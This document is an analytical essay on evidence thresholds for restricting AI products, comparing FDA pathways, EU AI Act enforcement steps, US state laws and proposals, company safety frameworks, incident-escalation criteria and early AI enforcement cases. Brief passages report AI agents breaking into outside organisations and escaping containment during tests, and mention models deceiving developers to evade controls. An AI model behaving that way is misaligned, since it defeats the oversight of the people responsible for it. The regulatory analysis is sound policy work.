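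That November, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and his senior colleague Vinay Prasad proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for such cases. The developer would have to identify the biological fault causing the disease, aim the therapy at that fault, and know how the disease progresses without treatment. It would then confirm that the therapy had reached its target and that patients improved. After successes in several patients in a row, the FDA could approve the product, and the developer would keep collecting data on lasting benefits and unexpected harms.

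In *Does The FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway Revolutionize The Way All Risks Are Analyzed?*, Witcher describes this as a shift from data to mechanism as the main source of evidence. The shift is less radical than it sounds when one faulty gene causes the disease and doctors can check that they have corrected it. Imatinib's early approval rested on similar reasoning. An argument from mechanism is still only as strong as the evidence for each step. The heart drugs of the 1980s also had a plausible mechanism, but they lacked good evidence that the extra heartbeats caused the deaths.

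The proposal has since become draft guidance, and two bioethicists at the University of Pennsylvania submitted comments on it in *Refining FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026). The wider rules are still changing. Kyle Diamantas, an FDA official, has backtracked on some policies that Makary issued in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. In October 2026 the agency announced a new framework for reviewing rare-disease drugs. One analyst told Jensen (2026), in *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, that it might leave investors with less of a "guessing game". Companies have to plan trials years ahead, so a threshold is much less useful if it changes whenever the leadership does.

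### Restraining a product instead of admitting one

An AI authority could adopt the pathway's provisional status almost unchanged. The label of a drug with accelerated approval must describe any uncertainty about its benefits, as RAPS's *Accelerated approval* explains. An order that restricts an AI product should likewise state which facts remain unproven. Otherwise, the public may treat the order as a finding of guilt, and the company could permanently lose customers over a false alarm.

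The duty to confirm is also worth keeping, but it has to fall on the authority that imposes the restriction. A drug company earns money throughout the provisional period, so it has little reason to hurry a trial that might end badly. A company under a restriction, however, loses money every day and will want to finish any study that could clear its product. The authority has less reason to hurry, so it should have to meet deadlines, even if the company supplies much of the data.

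The default on expiry is harder to transfer to AI restrictions. If an unconfirmed approval lapses, the drug leaves the market, but if an unconfirmed restriction lapses, a product that may be harmful returns. Expiry is still the better default for most AI restrictions, because it forces the authority to justify any extension and prevents a temporary measure from becoming permanent through neglect. A company could exploit this by withholding data until the restriction expired, but the authority could prevent that by pausing the deadline whenever the company is late with required evidence. For a potential catastrophe, the authority might reasonably keep the restriction in place until someone shows that the product is safe, but a restriction that could become permanent requires a much higher first-stage threshold.

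Other features of the pathway are specific to medicine. Patients with a grave illness can weigh the risks with a doctor and refuse the drug. An AI system can harm people who never chose to use it, and a restriction can take a product away from people who want to keep using it. Approval also lets researchers study a drug in use, although it makes recruiting for a trial harder. Restricting an AI product tends to stop evidence from accumulating, as a pause in Austin would have done.

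When a company says that it has fixed a fault and asks the authority to lift a restriction, the authority has to decide, as the FDA does, whether to admit a product on early evidence of benefit. A better score on a safety benchmark is then a surrogate endpoint, and it can mislead, as Waymo's assurances about its software updates did in Austin. The authority could lift the restriction provisionally, require a count of incidents on the road, and set the number of incidents at which it would reimpose the restriction.

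## Staged triggers in AI law and company safety frameworks

The European Union's AI Act lets regulators respond in steps when they suspect a problem with a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude. Independent experts can raise an alert, officials can demand documents, testers can examine the model, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, can have it taken off the market. The procedure mainly targets models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could do serious harm across the EU.

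The steps appear in the European Commission's *Article 90* (alerts), *Article 91* (requests for information), *Article 92* (evaluations), and *Article 93* (measures). The table quotes the evidence each step requires.

| Step | What it allows | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | A scientific panel warns the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator | "reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" |
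| Information request (Article 91) | The company must hand over documents | The information is "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Officials or outside experts test the model and may ask for its source code | The documents are "insufficient", or officials are investigating systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert" |
| Mitigation (Article 93) | The company must reduce the risk | The evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
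| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The company must limit or end the model's availability | "Where necessary and appropriate" |

The Act calls the last two steps requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores them.

The panel can issue an alert before anyone has been hurt. A majority of its members must vote for it, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The European Commission recruited 60 experts, so at least 31 have to agree. If 20 specialists in cyberattacks suspect a model and the other 40 members have no opinion, there is no alert. The stated reason for the rule is that an alert can have serious implications for a company. That seems overcautious, because the panel is only inviting the AI Office to look into the matter and can later correct, withdraw or close the alert.

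Officials can also begin an inquiry without the panel. They may request documents whenever they need them to check compliance, and may evaluate a model if the documents are insufficient. This makes the majority rule less harmful, since a worried minority of the panel can still try to persuade the AI Office informally.

The evidence required rises up to mitigation, but Article 93 sets no standard of evidence for a recall beyond the "necessary and appropriate" test that covers all its measures. Read literally, the article would let the Commission recall a model that nobody had evaluated. EU law generally requires measures to be proportionate, so a court would probably strike down a recall based on weak evidence. Even so, a company cannot tell in advance which finding would shut it out of the European market. Article 93 puts restriction and recall in the same clause, although in the earlier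 cost example a temporary restriction was worthwhile at a probability of harm of about 4%, and moving from there to a ban required about 50%.

The Act also sets no deadlines for the regulator. A request for information must give the company a deadline, but after an alert the Commission "may" use its powers and has no deadline for deciding. Recital 163, in the Act's preamble, is more definite than the article itself, describing alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". Article 93 also sets no expiry date for restrictions, so a restriction could outlast the concern that led to it because nobody reviewed it.

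A company can also end the process early by offering commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission may make these binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". This can be quick and sensible, but, as with a settlement before the second decision in a collective lawsuit, nobody finds out whether the original suspicion was right. The Commission could avoid that by accepting only commitments that include a date for retesting the model.

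### The state of enforcement in December 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

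The first requests about particular incidents went to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. In November the European Commission reported in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that the panel had contributed questions to these requests. The companies had to list every case in which a model breached containment, and explain whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since.

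The Commission's account of that meeting on 23 November mentions neither a qualified alert nor a formal evaluation. The panel could have issued an alert privately, since it sends alerts through a secure interface and Article 90 does not require anyone to publish them. But the AI Office did not need an alert to take the second step, and the experts contributed without one.

The procedure may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the EU can act on a suspicion about a model on the market but not on much stronger evidence about one still in the laboratory.

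Critics who want tougher enforcement have focused on the higher steps. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want it to build the capacity to verify what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. That capacity is still developing, and the AI Office is asking outside experts for advice on evaluating models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Call for participants*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

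Companies' declarations should be verified before they are used to justify a recall. Otherwise, the outcome would depend on how candid each company had been.

### Reporting serious incidents

The AI Act has a different trigger for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The report is due within 15 days of learning of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link, and within 10 days at the latest. The deadline is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

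Article 73's "reasonable likelihood" and the panel's "reason to suspect" under Article 90 sound similar but allow for different kinds of uncertainty. Under Article 73, the provider may be unsure whether its system caused the harm, but in most cases the harm must already have happened. If a hospital's AI system recommends a lethal dose and a nurse notices in time, the provider would probably not have to report it, even though the same fault might kill the next patient. Under Article 90, the harm may still be entirely in the future.

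The Commission's draft guidance further lowers the threshold for causation. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, an indirect link would be enough, for example through an incorrect medical analysis. This is reasonable because a report imposes little burden. A provider may also send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

The procedure for general-purpose models would benefit from two features of Article 73. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, and the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The second requirement protects the evidence for the next decision. However, the article sets no deadline for the complete report and no standard for deciding that the system did not cause the incident.

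Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds some of the missing deadlines. A company that signs it promises to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, send updates at least every four weeks, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The 60-day limit sets a deadline for the second-stage evidence, but it starts only when the incident is over.

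### American laws and proposals

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

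Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have proposed federal rules that go further. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Amodei set out his own plan that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

| Rule or proposal | What sets it off | What follows | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident, usually one that has done harm | A report to the state | A second stage |
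| RAISE Act | A safety incident | A faster report to the state | A second stage |
| Anthropic's bill | The government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The government can block the model | A lighter measure on weaker evidence |
| Amodei's plan | A model much stronger than the last | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before it helps build the next | A finding that would extend the wait |

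SB 53 requires a great deal of evidence even for a step as small as reporting an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that the theft of a model's weights must be reported only if it leads to actual harm. The thief is unlikely to tell the developer about such harm. The law defines a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, so a breach that harmed 10,000 people less severely could fall below that threshold. As an exception, the developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls even if nobody has been hurt, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

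Neither state can restrict a model just because it has received a report. Reports may prompt new legislation or an investigation, but the statutes don't specify which reports should lead to which response. The stronger version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed the Act after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

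Some people in the industry thought even these laws went too far. Collin McCune, who leads government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that SB 53 could squeeze out start-ups by regulating how companies develop AI. This is hard to reconcile with the law itself, whose most demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Leading the Future, a campaign group that the firm helps fund, chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target, arguing that such laws would hold back the country's AI industry. The worry that companies could face 50 different state laws is more serious, although two laws that both require a report impose a fairly small burden.

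A 2026 federal executive order deals with reviews of AI models before release. The planned release triggers such a review, so it can start without any sign of harm. But the reviewers look at safe and dangerous models alike, and a review is useful only if someone has decided what happens after a bad result.

Under Anthropic's bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, and it would not have required evaluators to be licensed. It would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite.

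It makes little sense to allow restrictions only when a risk is both catastrophic and imminent. Suppose holding back a model for three months costs $1 billion if the danger is not real and saves $99 billion if it is. By the cost formula, the delay is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 1%. A judge could hardly call a 1% risk imminent. Imminence also depends on timing, so a court might have to reject strong evidence of a harm that would take two years to develop.

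The case for the bill is that blocking a model is a serious step and officials make mistakes. Before the Mythos shutdown, a judge might have asked whether other models had the same vulnerability. But American courts already have a procedure for acting before the facts are settled. A law could let a judge block a model briefly on weaker evidence. The order would lapse unless the government met the higher standard by a set date.

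Amodei's wait would end automatically, a default that the other American measures lack. It also depends on the model's strength rather than on evidence of harm. For the wait to work as a first stage and not only as a delay, a law would have to specify how much stronger a model must be to trigger it and what testers would have to find to extend it. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and a government power to block risky training.

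David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. A fixed wait would be harder on a small laboratory with a single model than on a large one with several projects. But that unequal burden leaves open whether the wait would reduce the danger. Amodei opposes a general pause, so people who want one will find the plan too weak.

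### Alert thresholds and dangers that nobody can rule out

AI companies wrote their own staged rules before most of these laws existed. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could help cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. Google's tests also have a lower alert threshold, which warns that a model may soon reach the critical level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a successor might within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

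This is the warning line of a factory's control chart, applied to capability instead of harm. How far below the critical level it should be depends on the speed of progress. In the worst case, a model crosses the alert threshold just after a test, and nobody notices until the next one. The company then needs time to build the safeguards. The gap must therefore be at least

growth in capability per month × (months between tests + months to prepare safeguards).

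If scores rise by 4 points a month, and a company tests every three months and needs two months to prepare safeguards, its alert threshold has to be at least 20 points below the critical level. If scores rise twice as fast, the gap must be at least 40 points. A company that doesn't lower its alert threshold to match may get its warning too late. The first version of Google's framework, from May 2024, partly addressed this problem by tying tests to growth in computing power as well as to the calendar.

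Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken precautions without confirming that a model was dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which its policy required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In July OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. The system card, a safety document published with the release, said that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would treat it as if it could.

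Under this rule, the company has to act unless it can show that the model is safe. Failure to show this is stronger evidence of danger when the test is good at clearing safe models. Suppose that 15% of models at this level are dangerous, and that a good test clears 80% of the safe models and 5% of the dangerous ones. A model that this test does not clear has a 46% chance of being dangerous. If a poor test clears only 20% of the safe models and the same 5% of the dangerous ones, the chance is 17%, barely above the original 15%, because the test fails to clear most safe models too.

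This is not necessarily a flaw. If safeguards are burdensome, the company has a good reason to improve its tests. The safeguards in both cases were also light compared with withholding the model. Anthropic added protection against theft of the model's weights, and it added filters aimed at a narrow range of questions about weapons, so most users would seldom have noticed either. When the harm is so grave, 17% may well be enough evidence for safeguards like these, though it would be a poor basis for a recall.

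Neither announcement gave a date by which the company would settle whether the model was dangerous. The safeguards therefore stay in place by default, which is safer when the possible harm is catastrophic and has few drawbacks as long as the filters are accurate. But without a second stage, nobody learns how often the first stage raises false alarms. Anthropic and OpenAI could fix that by running the more expensive studies anyway, with real novices and harmless substitutes for dangerous materials, and publishing the results.

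Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. The threshold applies if the acceleration is observed or expected. In November 2026, the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

Acting on a forecast can eliminate the detection delay, and even let precautions start before the danger does. This is sensible when progress is fast and precautions take months. But a forecast is harder to refute than a test result. If the acceleration does not arrive by the following summer, the company can say that it is still coming. A rule that accepts expected progress as first-stage evidence should state what the company expects to observe and by when, so that the forecast can be proved wrong.

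A more basic limitation of all these frameworks is that the company making the judgment can also rewrite the rule. A promise in a company's framework may be stricter than any legal requirement but easier to abandon.

### Escalate, alert or discard

The laws and frameworks described so far each apply to one company or jurisdiction. Gomez and colleagues propose a way to decide which AI incidents need an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order and reaches one of three results. "Escalate" means countries should coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

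1. Did AI help to cause the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Is the incident outside the scope of the rules, as military uses often are?
3. Did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did someone steal its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, even if nobody has been harmed.
4. Does the incident share a cause with earlier ones? If so, assess them together.
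5. What kind of harm has occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require several countries?
7. Has it done permanent damage that affects other countries?
8. If it was a near miss, did it reveal a fault that other systems share?

The third criterion follows the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox. It suits dangers that leave little time to act and those where the developer sees the warning but not the harm.

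Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". It worked well for distinct, severe events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude, but was less reliable for harm spread across many small incidents. For example, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of people who had not consented, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. No single image would count as severe, so the assessors could escalate the case only because the fourth criterion groups related incidents.

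Even then the result depended on judgment. Escalation on grounds of severity requires level 4 on a five-point scale. By the scale's quantified descriptions, the images reached only level 3, though in several categories at once, and the scale has no rule for combining categories. The assessors were probably right to escalate, but others could have followed the same procedure and reached a different answer.

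The discarded cases suggest a problem with the order of the criteria. One was an alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so the case failed the first criterion and never reached the third, which exists for weapons like this. A procedure meant to catch danger early should not require confirmation of the cause first. It would have been better to label the case a provisional "alert" and set a date for checking the suspects' chat records. The procedure sets no date for returning to an alert, and no default if the missing facts never arrive.

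Some harms have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If this counts as an incident, it never ends, and a trigger based on it would always be active. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. The trigger would instead be an abnormal change in the rate of harm, its severity or who suffers it.

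A company could use the control chart described earlier. If it checked a random sample of a million users a week, it would expect about 700 with such signs, and an action line three standard deviations higher would be at about 779. If an update raised the rate from 0.07% to 0.08%, roughly three-quarters of the weekly samples would cross the line. The company could then detect a change that affected one user in 10,000, which news stories could not reveal.

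But a monitor that responds only to changes would miss a harm that had been constant since release, such as a chatbot making 100,000 people ill every week. Fixed limits for particular harms, which Gomez and colleagues would also allow, are therefore essential. Someone would have to estimate how many of the 500,000 would have had the same symptoms without the chatbot, which requires a comparison group. Companies would also need to agree on definitions, since each now measures something slightly different.

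The same paper criticises existing laws for thresholds that are either too vague to test or too extreme to be useful. It cites the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms as a middle course. These use several moderate measures, including whether the failure affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, lasts longer than 24 hours, reaches two or more member states or costs more than €100,000. A bank can check each of these within a day or so, but an AI developer has nothing to count when the threshold is "serious harm to a person's health".

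### Fixing the acceptable failure rate first

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes deciding in advance how strong the evidence must be, whereas the other rules in this section leave somebody to decide that afterwards. An authority announces the highest failure rate it will accept, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system has to work. Testers then sample the system's behaviour in those conditions and calculate an upper bound on its true failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if the bound is no higher than δ.

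Choosing δ is a value judgment, and Levy and Perl want officials to make it in public, much as they set speed limits knowing that some people will still die on the roads. The test itself is technical and does not require access to the model's internals. A developer that materially updates the system has to test it again against the same δ.

Their illustration is an emergency braking system that must recognise pedestrians despite glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. They borrow δ from aviation, where a critical function may fail at most once in a billion hours. The method is nowhere near that precise. It uses a result called Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error. To be 99% confident that the true rate is no more than t above the measured one, testers need

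ln(100) / (2t²) samples.

If t is 1%, that is about 23,000 samples, which is practical. If t is one in a billion, it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take some 73,000 years at a million tests a second.

RoMA, a tool that measures how a system responds to small disturbances, needs fewer samples because it assumes that the model's confidence scores follow a normal curve. In experiments with random typing errors in text, the scores often did not. The estimates were still good, at 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%, but that error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times as large as one in a billion. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee does not hold when the scores don't follow the curve. One of their remedies is to narrow the range of conditions until the scores fit, and to flag the conditions left out. A developer could use this to certify a system only for the conditions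 in which it does well.

The certificate would also miss many of the harms that AI regulators worry about. It covers random faults, not deliberate attacks, so it does not show whether a criminal could persuade a model to help with a weapon. It does not test for fairness either, so Workday could not use it to answer the claim that its software disadvantages older applicants.

The idea is much more promising for frequent, countable failures. A regulator could accept a failure rate of 1% for a customer-service system and check it with a few tens of thousands of samples. Levy and Perl designed a single pass-fail test, but an authority could also set two failure rates, one that leads to a restriction and a higher one to a recall. The Commission could do this under Article 93 without changing the law, by publishing in advance the failure rates at which it would consider each measure "necessary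 and appropriate".

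## What happened when authorities acted on early signals

How lenient a first stage should be depends partly on how often early warnings are wrong. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) found 88 cases in which someone said regulators had overreacted to a health or environmental risk, and concluded that only four were real false alarms. They were checking the claims of critics of precaution, who have long argued that early warnings are usually wrong. Several of these critics have published lists of unfounded health scares.

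### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, describes a study in which researchers searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a handful of critical books and websites.

A case counted as a false alarm only if an authority had acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Deciding to study the risk further did not count. Later science must also have shown, with at least "high confidence", that the activity did not pose that risk. The researchers took this phrase from the UN climate panel's scale, where it means 67% to 95%. They relied first on international scientific reviews, then on national ones, and used individual journal articles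 only if neither existed.

Counting the entries in their list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
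| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, causes bladder cancer in rats, so in 1977 the American government required a warning label. Scientists later found that the mechanism that causes the cancer in rats appears to be irrelevant in humans. In 1968, the FDA withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and it was slow to approve other uses even as evidence of safety accumulated. In 1971, there was a campaign to plant extra maize in case a fungal disease ruined the harvest again. The disease came back but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

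### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

The fourth false alarm is the best documented. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. New strains usually caused a few cases late in one flu season and many more the next. Two popular theories about flu cycles also predicted an epidemic around that time.

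In March the director of the CDC, David Sencer, recommended buying enough vaccine for all 200 million Americans. President Ford's expert advisers supported the plan unanimously, and Ford asked Congress for $135 million. One member of the CDC's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. According to some accounts, Sencer and a few colleagues discussed this during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. People had received only about a quarter of the available doses before the 1957 pandemic's main outbreaks began.

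Evidence then emerged that the virus was mild. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and a study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. The vaccination programme went ahead anyway and reached about 40 million people. By mid-December the CDC had reports of 107 cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, including six deaths. The disorder affected between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 vaccinated people, but fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The CDC suspended the programme, and no swine flu pandemic came that winter.

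Buying the vaccine was reasonable given what officials knew. The 1968 pandemic, the milder of the previous two, had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented half of a similar financial loss, it would have saved $1.95 billion, so spending $135 million was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. Hansen and Tickner likewise say that, even with hindsight, the decision was not obviously wrong.

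Injecting people was a separate decision that needed stronger evidence, because stored vaccine harms nobody. At the rates the CDC observed, vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have been followed by 1,000 to 2,000 cases of the nerve disorder. Sencer was right that waiting to distribute the vaccine was dangerous, but the government could have sent it to the states and held off on injecting healthy young people until a second outbreak appeared somewhere. The plan had no such condition, and no rule for what to do if new studies showed the virus was mild. Sencer said officials had reconsidered the programme three times, but they stopped it only when the vaccine seemed to be doing harm.

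### What the count leaves out

The study measures how often critics were right when they alleged a false alarm, which was in four of 88 cases. Estimating how often early action proves needless would require a list of everything that authorities did on weak evidence, including unnecessary rules that nobody criticised. Vaccine monitors did keep a complete list of their signals, and nine of the first ten were spurious. Those signals led mostly to internal checks rather than regulation, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the contrast shows how much the measured rate of false alarms depends on how researchers collect their cases.

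The study also makes it hard for a product to be shown to be safe. The largest group in the table is the 32 cases with unsettled evidence. If none of these risks is real, the number of false alarms could rise from 4 to as many as 36. Proof of safety is rare in any field. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category for substances probably not carcinogenic to humans. If a ban drives a product off the market, researchers also have less reason to keep studying it.

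Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that Hansen and Tickner's study classified some highly uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating statistical associations as causes and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The study does seem to have classified some risks as real too readily. It includes monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that the FDA generally recognises as safe, among the real risks. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify the cases differently, but they stand by their finding that genuine false alarms are few.

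Even when the study correctly counts a risk as real, the authority may not have responded well, because a rule can be too burdensome for the size of the risk. Two critics had written that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A federal research programme found that most forests were not known to be affected, but that acid rain had harmed some sensitive ones at high altitude, so the study counted the risk as real. The study's definition of a false alarm covers only action against harms that don't exist, although people complain at least as often about excessive action against small harms.

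The evidence about misses has the opposite bias. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on how governments have handled early warnings. The first, published in 2001, covered hazards from 1896 to 2000, and in every case the authorities had failed to act on a warning. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones, so the agency included Hansen and Tickner's chapter on false alarms in the second volume to fill the gap. The chapter concludes that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses. The comparison cannot establish which error is more common, because the misses were chosen for being misses, while the false alarms had to pass a strict test.

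Hansen and Tickner are more convincing on what makes a false alarm harmful. The saccharin warning did limited damage because other sweeteners were available, and the delay to food irradiation mattered less because food companies could improve their hygiene instead. They also suggest that authorities can quickly catch over-regulation, which was true of swine flu but not of saccharin. The flu programme had a natural end the following winter, but the saccharin warning label was required until Congress changed the law in 2000, 23 years after the requirement began.

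### Five AI cases

Nobody has compiled a similar list for AI, but five well-known cases have run long enough to follow from the first signal to a later finding or decision.

| Case | First signal | First official step | Later finding or decision | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, Italy | Press reports of tests, early 2023 | Block, 2 February 2023 | Authority confirms infringements, April 2025 | 26 months |
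| ChatGPT, Italy | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | Block, 30 March 2023 | Fine, November 2024; court annuls it, March 2026 | 19 months to the fine, 36 to the ruling |
| Cruise, California | Car drags a pedestrian, 2 October 2023 | Suspension, 24 October 2023 | Company admits a false report, November 2024 | 13 months |
| Tesla Autopilot, United States | Crashes at emergency scenes from January 2018 | Inquiry without restrictions, August 2021 | Recall, December 2023 | 28 months |
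| Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia | Sexualised images, late December 2025 | Blocks, 10 and 11 January 2026 | Access restored after promises of safeguards | 12 to 22 days |

### Replika and ChatGPT in Italy

Replika is a chatbot that acts as a friend, mentor or romantic partner. In early 2023 the press described tests in which it gave children unsuitable replies. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the order that Italy's data protection authority issued in response, shows that officials checked the app themselves. The app asked new users for a name, email address and gender but not an age, and it did not block users who said they were under age. The authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and Luka blocked the app in Italy.

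The authority's president issued the order alone, under a rule for urgent cases. Such an order becomes retroactively void unless the full board ratifies it at a meeting held within 30 days. This is a good safeguard against one person's haste, but the order had no other expiry date.

Luka asked the authority to lift the restriction on 31 March and again on 26 April. On 22 June the authority agreed to suspend it on six conditions, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), including an age check at registration and a waiting period to stop children who had been refused from immediately entering a different date of birth. The authority made its final decision in April 2025. Garante Privacy's press notice *AI* announced a €5 million fine and reported that the infringements alleged in 2023 had occurred. Luka's age checks were still deficient, and the company appealed.

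Restricting Replika was justified given what the authority knew in February 2023, because officials had confirmed the missing age check themselves and the possible harm to children was serious. The later finding supports the decision, although it mostly concerns facts that officials could see on the first day. It does not show how many children used Replika or whether the app harmed them. The next step was handled less well, because Luka did not get an answer until 83 days after its first request.

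On 20 March 2023, ChatGPT leaked some users' personal data and chat queries. The leak and wide press coverage led Italy's data protection authority to open an urgent investigation (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*). The authority objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on people's data, did not tell them about it, gave inaccurate information about them and did not check users' ages. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked access from Italy. OpenAI offered to meet on 3 April and asked in letters of 6 and 7 April for the order to be lifted.

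Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven by the end of April, including a clear privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and a page asking users their age. The authority would then suspend its restriction on ChatGPT. The service was available in Italy again on 28 April, 29 days after the authority ordered the restriction.

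The first signal justified an urgent inquiry, but the case for blocking ChatGPT was weaker than the case for blocking Replika. Everyone in Italy lost the service, while most of the remedies were notices and forms that the authority could have demanded by a deadline. Protecting children was the best reason for urgency, yet the page that OpenAI had to add relied on whatever age the user entered. The authority let the service run while giving the company until 30 September to start introducing proper age verification. The block probably made OpenAI respond faster. It was also short and had published conditions for ending it, which greatly reduced the damage if the block was unnecessary.

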